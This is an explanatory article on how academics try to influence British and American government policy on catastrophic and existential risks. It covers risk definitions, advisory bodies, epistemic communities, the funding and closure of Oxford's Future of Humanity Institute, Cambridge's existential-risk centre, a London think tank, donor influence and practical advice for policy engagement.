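# How academics influence government policy on catastrophic and existential risk

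## The risks, the institutions and what influence means

Academics who study pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence and other threats to large parts of humanity have tried for decades to change what governments do about them. They submit evidence to parliamentary inquiries, take advisory posts, sit on international panels, write for the public and talk to officials in private. Since the early 2000s universities have founded centres that study these threats as a class, and governments have started to adopt the field's vocabulary. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, cite a chapter on existential risk in the British chief scientific adviser's 2014 annual report and a 2017 report sponsored by the Finnish government. In December 2022 the United States Congress defined the field's two central terms in law. Whether academics changed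 what these governments did depends a good deal on what one means by influence.

### Catastrophic and existential

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to a large part of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the later work on existential risk builds on the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

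Catastrophic and existential risks differ in whether humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, well above the threshold for a global catastrophe in a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives that threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Yet, as Bostrom points out, the pandemic barely shows on a graph of world population. The societies it struck recovered, so it was catastrophic but not existential, or "endurable" rather than "terminal" in the terms of Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks*.

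The outer edge of the second definition is less settled. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that extinction alone is too narrow a test, because other outcomes would be about as bad: a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, say, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. Congress took the narrow course all the same. In the U.S. Code an existential risk is the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", while a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. So an academic who tells a congressional aide that permanent world dictatorship is an existential risk is right by the philosophers' usage and wrong by the statute. (The dictatorship would still count as a global catastrophic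 risk, so the practical loss is small, but the two could talk at cross purposes for some time.)

### Who decides and who advises

In Britain the Prime Minister, the Cabinet and the ministers under them decide most policy. Civil servants, who stay when governments change, draft the options, estimate their costs and carry out the minister's choice. The Treasury can refuse to fund it. Parliament passes legislation and questions ministers through its committees, but the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. A British academic who wants to change policy therefore usually has to persuade a minister or the officials who brief one.

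In the United States, the President and the heads of departments run the executive, while Congress independently writes the laws and the budget. Members of Congress rely on personal and committee staff, who draft bills, meet visitors and often know the text of a bill better than the member does. An American academic can therefore start with either branch, but one branch may undo what the other has agreed to.

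Science advisers work alongside this machinery but make no decisions. Harold Wilson appointed the first British government chief scientific adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. The government notice *Professor Dame Angela McLean takes up role of Government Chief Scientific Adviser* describes the job as giving independent advice to the Prime Minister and Cabinet and running the Government Office for Science. Many departments also have their own chief scientific adviser, sometimes on secondment, a temporary job in government for someone whom another body employs or pays. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, joined the Foreign Office, now the FCDO, on secondment.

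Academics also advise governments through committees. Britain's Council for Science and Technology advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on strategic questions. Its newest members include a Manchester dean who had previously advised the Department for Transport (University of Manchester, *Prof Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology*, 2026). The nearest American body is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members are volunteers from outside the federal government. The president chooses them and can choose few academics. When Donald Trump set up his council in January 2025, it was to have up to 24 members, with scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). He named the first 13 in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of large technology companies,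 and Jacob Taylor noted that university scientists were nearly absent (*White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026).

The 2022 law gives a fair idea of how marginal an academic's formal role normally is. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must work with designees from a list of sixteen groups of senior officials, from the National Security Adviser to the Secretary of Transportation. An academic without a government post could take part only under the list's seventeenth entry, which covers any other stakeholders the two consider appropriate. The report goes to four committees of Congress, and a new one is due every ten years.

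### Four things to influence

An academic whom any of these people listens to can affect four things: whether a risk is on the agenda, the words officials use to describe it, the decision, and how it is carried out. To illustrate the differences, suppose that a British epidemiologist wants the government to stockpile protective masks for the next pandemic.

At first, nobody in the health department is working on masks. An academic gives a talk about them, an official remembers it, and six months later the question is on a list sent to the minister's office. The risk is now on the agenda, but nobody has agreed to act on it.

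Officials next write up the problem. The epidemiologist may care more about their wording than about anything else in the file, because it can affect a great deal of spending. If they write "pandemic influenza", the department may plan to protect hospital staff with cheap surgical masks. If they write "an unknown pathogen that spreads through the air", it has to consider tight-fitting respirators, and probably also workers at power stations and food warehouses, who cannot stay at home either.

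The minister can then approve the whole stockpile, approve half of it, or ask for a further study, which is often a way of refusing. If she approves it, somebody still has to buy masks that meet the specification, keep them dry, replace them before the straps deteriorate and check that they fit the people who will wear them. If this work is neglected, the government can have a warehouse of useless masks eight years after approving the stockpile.

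The American law changed at two of these points on its way through Congress. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises the bill of June 2022, which required the President to establish an interagency committee and defined global catastrophic risk to include events that could "destroy" human civilisation. The enacted law omits "destroy" from the definition and gives the assessment to two officials instead of the committee. Omitting the word probably matters little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it. Losing the committee looks more serious, because it could have kept meeting between reports. An adviser could easily have succeeded on one of these points and failed on the other.

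Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gathered earlier research suggesting that expert networks are more likely to persuade when they try to shape the terms of the first debate than when they try to influence the decision itself. They are also more likely to succeed in technical phases of policy than over broad political beliefs. If so, the epidemiologist should put her effort into the wording and the mask specification, and expect less influence over whether the minister says yes. These findings are best treated as a rule of thumb because they come largely from single case studies, a weakness Cross herself criticises.

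An academic's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the government did and what it would have done without her. If it bought 200 million masks and would have bought 150 million anyway, her influence on the decision was 50 million masks. Access means that she attended the meetings, and visibility means that people quoted her. Both are much easier to count than influence, and she can have plenty of both without any influence, for instance if the Treasury had set the money aside before she arrived. A colleague whom no journalist has heard of can still have influence, for instance if the masks work ten years later because of two pages on strap materials that the colleague sent to an official.

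The definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that three epidemiologists made the same case, and that any one of them would have been enough. Take away any one and the government still buys the masks, so each of them has a counterfactual influence of zero, although the three together brought the purchase about. It is often more sensible, then, to ask about a group than about a person. (In neither case can anyone observe the government that never heard the advice, which is why researchers need indirect methods for estimating influence.)

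### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. The definition appears in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members of an epistemic community share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether knowledge is valid, and a policy aim.

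A group must have all four features to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but not an aim, though a circle of Keynesian economists with a programme for governments could qualify. Haas holds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is a demanding standard, and perhaps not many real networks of experts would meet it.

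Leaders may not know what their own country's interest is on a technical problem, and a crisis can prompt those who usually don't ask to seek advice. They turn to specialists, who explain causes, rule out options they think unworkable and propose others. The leaders still choose, but from a narrower set of options. If members of the specialists' network then get posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can continue to influence policy after the crisis.

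This explains why a government can come to want something different even when its power and wealth have not changed, which a theory built only on power and wealth has trouble explaining. In one of the founding cases, which concerned nuclear war, Emanuel Adler argued that a network of American arms-control experts developed the ideas behind the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, and that these ideas then spread from the United States to other governments.

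The notion leaves out a good deal of politics. Cross sets out the main complaints, starting with the tendency of scholars who use it to take the experts' access for granted and overlook rivals who may be more convincing. Critics also say that the experts may be serving their careers or their countries, and that they may need a political coalition to have any effect, in which case they bargain like everybody else and their knowledge is only one source of their influence. Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve, and that leaders sometimes call them in to justify a policy already chosen and to share the blame if it fails. He adds that experts brought in this way can still move the policy somewhere the leaders had not intended. He also sets aside whether the advice is correct, so a united network that was wrong about masks but got its way would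 count as a success.

Researchers on catastrophic and existential risk fit the description only in part. They share a concern for humanity's survival and want governments to do more to protect it, but they agree less about the causes of catastrophe. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a field in which some study sudden events, such as an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic, and others expect slower collapses in which several smaller failures compound. Cross hypothesizes that internally cohesive networks are more persuasive than divided ones. If she is right, specialists in a single risk, who share methods and data, have an advantage over people who speak for the whole class of risks.

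### Why these risks are a hard case

According to Haas, governments turn to experts when they are uncertain, so they should be especially likely to seek advice on these risks. However, the experts are uncertain too, because the worst outcomes have no precedents and the rest have few. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he adds that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

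Even a reassuring calculation does not settle much, for a reason that Bostrom takes from work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The calculation may be wrong, and that possibility belongs in the total:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it does. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. The reasoning is correct, but it is hard to see what a minister should do with it, since nearly all of the estimated risk now depends on two guesses. The research that Cross summarises found that experts were more persuasive when they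 had respected quantitative data and when the problem was natural rather than social. Most of the risks that worry Bostrom come from human technology, and experts on those risks have neither advantage.

Politicians and scientists also fear different mistakes. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite Claire Craig, who has written on how British officials communicate risk, as observing that politicians worry about having failed to act when they should have, while scientists worry about reporting a finding that turns out not to be robust. People who work in the system doubt that the politicians' fear makes them cautious early. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who deal with the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many were sceptical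 of existing arrangements, and several thought better ones would appear only after a disaster of some size. In early 2020 a UN policy lead on health security told them that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Sixteen people found largely through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent all policymakers, but officials have no obvious motive to criticise their own field.

Politicians who fund preparation for a disaster may also be out of office by the time it helps anyone. A minister who buys masks has to pay for them now. If no pandemic comes before the next election, she has to justify a warehouse of unused masks, and if one comes ten years later, a successor gets the credit. The delay is more extreme for existential risks. Bostrom calculates that the Earth could still support at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. He ranks existential risks, including those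 that wouldn't cause extinction, above other risks largely because so many future lives are at stake, but almost none of those people can vote now. A few British parliamentarians have tried to make up for this with an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which began work in January 2018 and has no decision-making power.

Some of the benefit also goes to other countries. Masks are an easy case because they protect the taxpayers who bought them. A strict safety rule for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would protect every country, but the country that adopted it would pay for it and might lose some research to less careful neighbours. An academic who recommends such a rule is asking a government to spend its own voters' money largely on the safety of people elsewhere, and any government can reasonably prefer to let another go first.

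## University centres, think tanks and their funders

An academic who hopes to persuade a government to bear such costs can work from an ordinary university department, join a university centre that studies these risks, or leave for an independent think tank. The table roughly compares these options for Britain.

| | Ordinary department | University centre | Independent think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
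| Credibility | High on one's own subject | The university's name helps, though officials may not know the field | Depends on the staff's record and on who pays |
| Speed | Slow, but few people need to agree | Slow, with the university between the centre and its money | Fast |
| Freedom to lobby | Wide, with little time to use it | Wide, with somewhat more time | Wide, and part of the job |
| Job security | Good for those with permanent posts | Poor: mostly fixed-term contracts | Lasts as long as the grants |
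| Who pays | The state, students and research councils | Mostly donors, some public grants | Almost entirely donors |

It is easy to underrate how much an established university department helps an academic influence policy. John Edmunds, the modeller who joined the Foreign Office on secondment, came from a school of public health and did not first have to persuade officials that his field existed. Specialists in nuclear weapons or machine learning are often in the same position. Researchers who study human extinction as such have a harder time, because hardly any department teaches the subject or wants to pay for it.

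University centres, think tanks and their funders differ less in their ability to lobby than one might expect. English universities are charities, and a charity may argue for a change in the law that serves its purposes, provided it does not back a political party or make campaigning its only activity. Few academics come near that limit. Think tanks have an advantage mostly because their staff are free to call officials during working hours, when academics may be teaching.

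### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The university found him a donor. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book on people who work on these risks, Bostrom heard that the philanthropist James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute lore, the university also held a dinner where it seated donors beside exciting academics.

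*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an account of the institute by one of its longest-serving researchers. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff studied catastrophes in the time they could keep free from that project. The Martin School, the Oxford body that Martin had endowed, gave about £2.5 million up to 2014. The reinsurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers who all use the same catastrophe models might fail together. Private donors gave roughly £1 million before 2016.

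The institute's funding grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away much of their fortune, granted the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave in the first decade. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff.

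The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its contracts and handle its grants. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day the institute could use it. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, so much of its £13.3 million in funding remained unspent while researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The closing notice, which 404 Media quoted, attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds".

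This account comes from the institute's side, and Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased. He records what the faculty did but gives almost no reason for it, except to remark that the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring. A better case for the faculty, which is conjecture and not a statement by Oxford, is that it was employing biosecurity and AI researchers whose work its philosophers could hardly judge. The researchers were funded by gifts that might stop, and the faculty would have had to deal with the staff if they did. According to The Decoder, the institute concedes in its final report that more effort on university politics and relations with the faculty might have prevented the closure.

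The institute failed when it had the most money. This complicates an academic's choice of where to work, because a university can leave a post unfilled even when a donor will pay for it.

### The Cambridge centre and its founders

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The centre had no track record yet, but its founders were already established. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Rees was the Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords. Tallinn was a wealthy co-founder of Skype.

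A professor with a named chair can propose a new centre to the university without risking his job. A member of the Lords can question ministers in the chamber and invite officials to a meeting with some confidence that they will come. A research associate on a fixed-term contract might know more about the subject than anyone at that meeting, but could not call it herself. The centre helped to set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which needed parliamentarians willing to run it. Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta, one of the centre's advisers, also organised workshops with the Vatican.

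This kind of standing belongs to the person rather than the centre. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later advertised for a programme manager, it still introduced itself by naming Lord Rees and his title. It has had more trouble keeping the people who came after him. *University of Cambridge* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, describes the institute's $1 million grant to the centre. The institute's support paid for a director for five years. Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, but by November 2024 he was leaving for a vice-deanship at Columbia University, and Cambridge was advertising for a successor on a one-year contract.

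The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a post that could be taken part-time or on secondment, and that might become permanent if a new master's degree in global risk succeeded. The degree is a sensible way to escape dependence on donors, since students pay fees every year and universities rarely close courses that fill. But teaching it takes staff time away from research and policy work.

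S.M. Amadae was director by August 2025, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2025) was recruiting a research assistant to work for her three days a week for twelve months. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026) still described her as the new director in May 2026. Because the centre is part of the university, it files no accounts of its own. Its size is also hard to determine. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* (2026) lists 53 people, 27 of them academic staff, but they also work for two AI centres housed alongside it. In 2026 the University of Cambridge was recruiting an assistant professor in global risk for the centre, also for a fixed term.

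### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, grew out of this community, but its co-founder and chief executive, Angus Mercer, has a background in government. He is a lawyer who was head of external affairs at Britain's Department for International Development. He also wrote speeches in the Secretary of State's office, according to his profile on the site of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He knew how policy papers reach ministers and needed academics to provide the content.

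In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on British resilience to extreme risks. Its eleven authors included Toby Ord and others from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as well as researchers from Cambridge. Three of the eleven later held positions at the think tank. In May 2024 its *Our Team* page listed 11 staff, including Cassidy Nelson, formerly at the Oxford institute, as head of biosecurity policy and Jess Whittlestone, formerly at Cambridge, as head of AI policy. Piers Millett joined the board in November 2024.

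The think tank has grown quickly. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* (2025), a summary of company filings under the think tank's original name, gives 15 employees for the year to 30 November 2024, seven more than the year before. The think tank had £3.84 million in the bank, but its liabilities almost equalled its assets, leaving net assets of £272. This is probably no cause for alarm, since an organisation that receives a grant in advance normally records the unspent part as a liability. The accounts do not report income, so the grants are the best guide to it. Sophie Dannreuther, the other founder, left the board at the end of December 2024.

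The think tank added seven staff in a year, which the Oxford institute could not do after 2020 even with far more money. But the think tank has no university supporting it and no income from student fees, so if two or three donors lost interest, it would have to shrink just as fast.

### A handful of donors

By October 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended £4 million over three years for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and promised to match what the think tank raised elsewhere, up to another £3 million. That made Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the think tank's largest known funder. It had earlier been the Oxford institute's most important funder.

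The other large source is Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly his money, had given the think tank over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. (Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many consider existential risk one of the top priorities.) According to a copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki, the fund has given about $152 million since 2019. Its annual giving rose from $2 million in the first year to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025.

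The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how it divides the money. Twelve evaluators each estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software turns these judgements into amounts, which he can then adjust. In 2025 the process produced $34.33 million of recommendations, including $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, though most of the second sum was conditional on other donors matching it. The six evaluators on the main panel had allotted the governance centre nothing, and its money came from a smaller panel and from an average of all the evaluators' views. The zero doesn't necessarily mean that the main panel thought poorly of the centre, since evaluators may leave an applicant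 to somebody else, but it does illustrate how much a grant can depend on the opinions of a few people.

Less than 2 per cent of this money goes directly to universities. The fund lists only three such grants: $311,000 to an AI governance group at Oxford, $170,000 to Cornell and $101,000 to Toronto. The Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded is not on the list, though its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was one of the evaluators. It is not clear why universities get so little. They may not apply, or what happened at Oxford may have made the evaluators wary of funding them.

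### The collapse of FTX

For nine months in 2022, the field seemed to have a third big donor. In February, Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to a Reuters report carried by MalaysiaNow (2023). At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each. Reuters calculated that university-linked projects accounted for over $13 million (repeated by CryptoRank), which is about a tenth of the money.

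FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found that some researchers never received grants they had counted on, while others were trying to return theirs before anyone ordered them to. American bankruptcy law lets the people who wind up a company recover certain payments it made in the two years before it failed, and FTX's grant fund was less than a year old. Researchers could therefore owe money they had already spent on expenses such as an assistant's salary. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, dropped out when his funding fell through.

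Most senior people in the field had other income when they lost the donor, but a student whose only grant came from that donor lost all their funding. Total funding seems to have recovered fairly soon. Tallinn's fund roughly doubled its giving between 2022 and 2023, and Open Philanthropy made its large grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience within two years. The field did, however, become more dependent on the remaining donors.

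The damage to its reputation is harder to measure. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main charity, and $15 million to Longview, another grant-making body with ties to two people at the fund. These were Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who advised the fund, and Nick Beckstead, who helped run it. Beckstead and Ord had also co-written the chapter on existential risk in the British chief scientific adviser's 2014 report. This doesn't make the chapter wrong, and the grants may have been proper. But a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and an official deciding whether to invite someone from this field can now find the connection in a few minutes.

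### Do the donors set the agenda?

Donors can steer a field without giving instructions, because they choose which applicants to fund and applicants write their proposals accordingly. Open Philanthropy made its grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience under two headings, AI and biosecurity. In 2024 the think tank had a head of policy for each of those subjects and a third for risk management in general. Tallinn's 2025 round gave $2,035,000 to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, and $30,000 to a group that works on feeding people after a global disaster. Tallinn was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, so he is funding advice on how governments should treat an industry in which he has had a stake.

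The usual defence of relying on large donors is that nobody else would have paid for the research. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and in 2005 the study of human extinction had none of these. He adds that public funding also influences what researchers study, which critics of philanthropy tend to miss. Much of what the Oxford institute published in its early years was work that grants required and that its members thought less important. He quotes a complaint from the time that the institute was having to "chase academic funding pots". By his account, large donors allowed the researchers to return to their own priorities.

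The dates give some support to this. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009, and the institute hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, when its money still came mainly from the Martin School. The large grants from donors who cared about AI began in 2015, so at Oxford the donors expanded an interest that already existed.

The argument that research councils will not pay for this work has weakened over time. The European Research Council, a public body, later awarded the Oxford institute €2 million for work on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. In April 2026 the Cambridge centre was hiring for a programme to give civil servants better access to research, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed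 Term)* (2026). Neither grant is strictly for studying extinction, but research councils now fund related subjects.

Donors probably did not invent the agenda, and public funding would have had distortions of its own. But donors have left work on some risks small. The Cambridge centre, which has had a wider mix of funders, published on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions in 2022. Ministers can get advice on AI or engineered pandemics from a think tank with full-time staff, but for advice on volcanoes they depend on an academic being available.

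### What it costs an academic career

Suppose the epidemiologist working on masks has a two-year contract at a university centre and normally writes two papers a year. She spends one day a week working with the health department. By the end of the contract she has published three papers instead of four and has been applying for jobs for six months, but the department has not yet decided whether to buy the masks. If it buys them a year later, the jobs she applied for will already have been filled.

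Appointment panels make this worse because they give credit for work they can read. Sandberg recalls that outside members of the faculty sat on the Oxford institute's panels, and that some hires had to be people whose output those members could understand. When Cambridge looked for a director for its centre in 2024, it required a doctorate, an internationally recognised record of research and publications, and proven ability to raise money. Candidates also had to be able to present the centre's work to collaborators, the public, the media and funders. The list did not mention officials or ministers, although the centre had told a funder the year before that it had advised the British government, the European Union and the United Nations. The university presumably chose criteria that would help keep the centre open.

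Pay also favours think tanks over universities. In April 2026, Cambridge advertised a fixed-term research associate post at £37,694 to £46,049. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's advertisement *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, with a deadline in January 2026, gave a range of £70,000 to £90,000. The jobs are not equivalent, and the think tank's could go to someone more senior, but even its lowest salary is about 50% more than the university's highest.

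Jess Whittlestone moved to a think tank from Cambridge, where she had been a senior research fellow and deputy director of an AI programme, according to *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, a profile on the site of CSaP, the university's science and policy centre. In the announcement of her new post, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, she praised the think tank for "turning academic expertise into real policy impact", though people usually speak well of new employers. A university that rewards papers will tend to lose the researchers who are best at talking to governments, and the think tank that hires them then depends on other academics to keep producing the expertise.

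## Preparing advice that officials can use

Suppose the epidemiologist has her university post and still wants the government to stockpile masks. She has written a paper on how a new virus could spread through the air, but an official can do very little with it because it ends in a finding. The official needs a proposal that the office has the power to carry out, and needs it before the decision is made. Most of the work of turning the finding into a proposal happens before any meeting.

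Plenty of people have written about how to do it. Oliver and Cairney, in *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy* (2019), searched for advice to academics in the summer of 2018 and kept 86 publications, 34 of them from the previous two years. They condensed the advice into eight recommendations:

1. Do high-quality research.
2. Make it relevant and readable.
3. Learn how policy is made.
4. Be accessible to policymakers, and be flexible and humble with them.
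5. Choose between being an issue advocate and an honest broker.
6. Build relationships with policymakers, and agree ground rules.
7. Be entrepreneurial, or find somebody who is.
8. Keep asking whether to engage at all, and whether it is working.

Oliver and Cairney are critical of this literature. Most of the 86 publications were blogs, letters and editorials, largely by people who considered themselves successful at influencing policy. The writers often cited one another, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing, so a common tip may come from the experience of a few people. Hardly anyone has tested whether academics who follow the tips have more influence than those who don't.

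Some of the recommendations also conflict. Academics are told to be humble, which means listening and leaving policy design to others, but also to be entrepreneurial, which means cold-calling officials and, in the words of one of the 86, learning to "sell the sizzle". Oliver and Cairney think most people probably can't seem humble, authoritative and authentic at once. Building relationships conflicts with staying independent, because an academic who designs research with a department gives up some control over the questions and may find it harder to criticise the department afterwards. Some writers want academics to speak for their whole discipline, while others tell them never to leave their own specialism.

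The first recommendation is hard to follow for anyone who studies catastrophes. Advisers on research quality favour randomised trials and reviews that pool many studies. Researchers can test masks, but they cannot run a randomised trial of a nuclear war.

### Who decides, and when

The person who can grant a request is often not the most senior person available. If the epidemiologist wants a stockpile, she needs the minister and the Treasury. Once the minister has approved it, the official who drafts the specification is probably more useful to her than either if she wants it to contain tight-fitting respirators rather than surgical masks. Oliver and Cairney add that policy is made in many places at once, each with its own rules, and that someone officials trust in one place may be unknown in another.

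*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, which Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes wrote as a guide for the Cambridge centre's own researchers, suggests going to political advisers for a short campaign and to civil servants for a long one. It advises academics who want support from Members of Parliament to begin with a few, and to look up the interests and history of anyone they are about to meet. The guide also describes six of the centre's projects, including parliamentary ones and one on advising the Cabinet Office, for which it recommends following a script rather than improvising.

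The guide is based on a survey of nine of the centre's experts, interviews with six experts, one policy broker and one policymaker, and a two-hour focus group with 26 people from the centre. The policymaker was also affiliated with the centre. The guide therefore describes what an experienced group thinks worked, and the officials they advised might well remember some of it differently.

The timetable matters about as much as the name. The states that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, meet every December, and Rios Rojas and colleagues give the example of an expert who offers advice around July. They don't explain why the expert acts five months ahead, but delegations presumably settle their positions well before they travel. Even an accurate paper may be too late to influence that year's meeting if it reaches them in November.

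Budgets and treaty meetings follow a calendar, but many of the larger opportunities to influence policy do not. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians want to act, all at the same time. The short period when this happens is called a policy window. An academic can do little about when a problem becomes urgent or whether politicians care, but she can have a proposal ready, with costs and a draft specification, and keep it up to date. Oliver and Cairney warn that the wait may last years or decades, and that the effort may never produce results. A crisis can suddenly shift attention from one subject to another, but this happens rarely.

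COVID-19 should have created an opportunity to improve pandemic preparation if anything could. Before the pandemic, several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had expected better arrangements only after a disaster. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), report that American funding to prevent future pandemics barely rose after COVID-19. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained only about $2 billion of new spending on prevention, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. The problem was undeniable and proposals were available, so presumably the will to pay for them was missing.

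A policy window may also open for a different subject from the one an academic wants to raise. Early in the pandemic, Nathan and Hyams asked an interviewee who works on British research policy about threats from future technology. The interviewee soon turned to what COVID-19 had taught the government about its own procedures, which is a sensible thing for an official to think about. But an academic who makes a proposal about engineered viruses or AI at such a moment has to show how it follows from the disaster everybody is discussing, and sometimes it doesn't.

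### One request, or a range of options

The mask paper could support requests for a stockpile, a tighter specification, a contract with a factory, regular checks on the straps, a register of people who can test how a mask fits, or more research. If the epidemiologist makes all of these requests, the official has to choose among them and may reasonably pick more research, which is cheap and commits nobody to action. She would do better to make one request and be able to say what it would cost.

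Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest that an academic who asks for more resources for one thing could also recommend spending less on another. This is a good way to get a finance ministry to take the request seriously, but whoever runs the programme she proposes to cut then has a reason to oppose her. Rios Rojas and colleagues highly recommend testing the proposal on former civil servants or government advisers, who know which objections will come up and have no budget to defend. The group also wants academics to show politicians that a recommendation won't lose them votes.

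All this assumes that the academic should ask for something. In a 2007 book, the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished the issue advocate, who argues for one option, from the honest broker, who sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. As an advocate, the epidemiologist would tell the minister to buy respirators, whereas an honest broker would describe what surgical masks, respirators and no stockpile would each cost and achieve.

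An academic has good reasons to act as an honest broker rather than an advocate when the event she fears has never happened. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the forecaster's record, as they can with a weather forecast, so an official has to decide whether to trust her. Someone who has wanted respirators for ten years has an obvious motive to think a pandemic likely. Specialists also disagree about these risks, and an advocate can easily leave the minister unaware of the disagreement. Oliver and Cairney list the usual consequences for academics who take sides: colleagues criticise them or stop taking their scholarship seriously, and politicians use them to make a decision they have already taken look respectable.

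The case for the advocate starts with the lack of anyone else to press for action on a disaster that has never happened. After a disaster, survivors, bereaved families and often a public inquiry press for change without any help from academics. If the only people who have studied an unprecedented disaster present three options equally favourably, a busy minister will tend to choose whichever requires no action that year. The honest broker has also already made one choice for the minister by deciding which risk deserved the minister's time.

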